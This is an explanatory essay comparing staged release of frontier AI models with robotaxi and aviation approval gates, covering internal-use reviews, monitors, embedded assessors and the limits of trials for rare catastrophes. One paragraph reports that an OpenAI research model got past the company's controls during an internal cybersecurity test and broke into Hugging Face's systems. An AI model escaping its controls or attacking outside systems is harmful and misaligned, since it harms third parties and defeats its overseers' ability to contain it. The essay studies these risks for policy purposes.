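OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before employees can use a model in their work, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

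Even when only employees use it, the model has access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. In that respect, internal use is closer to a robotaxi's first drive on public roads than to a test on a closed track.

OpenAI also raises its requirements as a model becomes more capable. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it needed stronger safeguards before release.

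Some AI models are released first to selected customers. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the US government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The government's review system was officially voluntary, but some in the industry doubted that it was voluntary in practice (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis*). In April, Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix security flaws.

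A developer that chooses its own early users can leave out those likely to criticize it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the users instead. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing an unflattering result.

Outside assessors have recently begun to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends giving them employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo therefore has an interest in arguing for such work, but it is right on its main point that a test of the finished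 model cannot show how the company used earlier versions.

### How the gates compare

| AI gate | Nearest vehicle or aircraft gate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Review before staff use | Controlled tests before California's first permit | The developer grants its own permission |
| Review before public release | California's permit for driverless deployment | No fixed amount of earlier use |
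| Capability levels | Failure classes for aircraft functions | No maximum failure probability attached |
| Early access for selected customers | A small robotaxi fleet in one district | Early users may be unlike later ones |
| US review of GPT-5.6 | A state permit or type approval | Officially voluntary |
| Embedded assessors | Audits of a car maker's safety management | Assessors advise and report, but do not license |

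OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires a counterpart to the safety case, a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk that includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI sets in advance the performance levels that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but decides whether it has by a "holistic judgment". This resembles Waymo's internal reviews more than the fixed success rate for automatic landings.

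The framework treats a single round of tests as showing the minimum a model can do, because better tools or instructions may bring out more. An AI developer therefore has to judge whether to release a model without knowing everything it can do. A car's ODD, by contrast, is supposed to set the limits of what the maker will let the car attempt.

The standards for judging general-purpose AI also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI described its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Aviation has kept its target for automatic landings for decades because landing remains the same task.

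The most important difference is who decides when a system can move to the next stage of deployment. Waymo could decide this for itself in Minneapolis, but not in California. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements.

### Can a small first stage contain a catastrophe?

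Supporters of staged release argue that no other source of evidence is as good. Developers cannot foresee everything that millions of people will ask of a model, and a limited release reveals some of it while exposing fewer people. In its framework, OpenAI applies this argument to manipulation, such as political influence campaigns, which it thinks it can often address better by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. Releasing a model to everyone at once would expose more people to the same faults, while a model kept inside the company provides no evidence about public use and can still do harm there.

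Experts seem to value staged deployment, but not as a top priority. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including deploying powerful models in stages. Staged deployment was not among the survey's eight priority measures, which included risk assessments and outside audits before deployment. Few of the experts worked in industry, and the survey recorded their opinions, not how well the measures worked in practice.

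Critics object that staging cannot put a useful limit on rare catastrophic harm. OpenAI's framework covers single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model contributed to such an incident once in ten million requests, the trial of 600,000 requests would have a 94 per cent chance of finding nothing. A service with a billion requests a day would then face about 100 such incidents a day. A robotaxi trial can miss a rare fault too, but one crash harms only the people nearby. Rolling back an AI model does little good if its first failure is a disaster.

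That failure may also happen before the first release. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the company's controls during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had not planned to release the model that did most of this, so no pre-release gate could have stopped it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise says that risks now emerge during development.

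Supporters can reply that OpenAI learned from the incident, which led to stricter gates. Staging should work this way when early failures are survivable, but it does not ensure that they will be.

Aircraft manufacturers have to address the worst failures by analysis before an aircraft carries passengers, rather than rely on staged deployment. Nobody can yet do this for AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard for them to match aviation's standards. EASA's initial limits on machine learning in aircraft are a cautious response to a similar difficulty.

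Staged deployment is a reasonable way to manage most harms from general-purpose AI, but its critics are right that it is not enough for catastrophic ones. A hospital can reasonably extend an agent's permissions in steps if each mistake affects one patient and staff can take the work back. A developer can use a limited hosted release to find ordinary faults. But a clean trial should not be the main reason to release a model that could help kill large numbers of people. The developer needs a convincing argument that its safeguards will hold before it gives such a model access to outside systems, even for its own staff, and before it publishes the weights. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before adequate safeguards are in place. That commitment is closer to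 aviation's rule than gradual release is, provided that someone outside the company can check whether it is kept.
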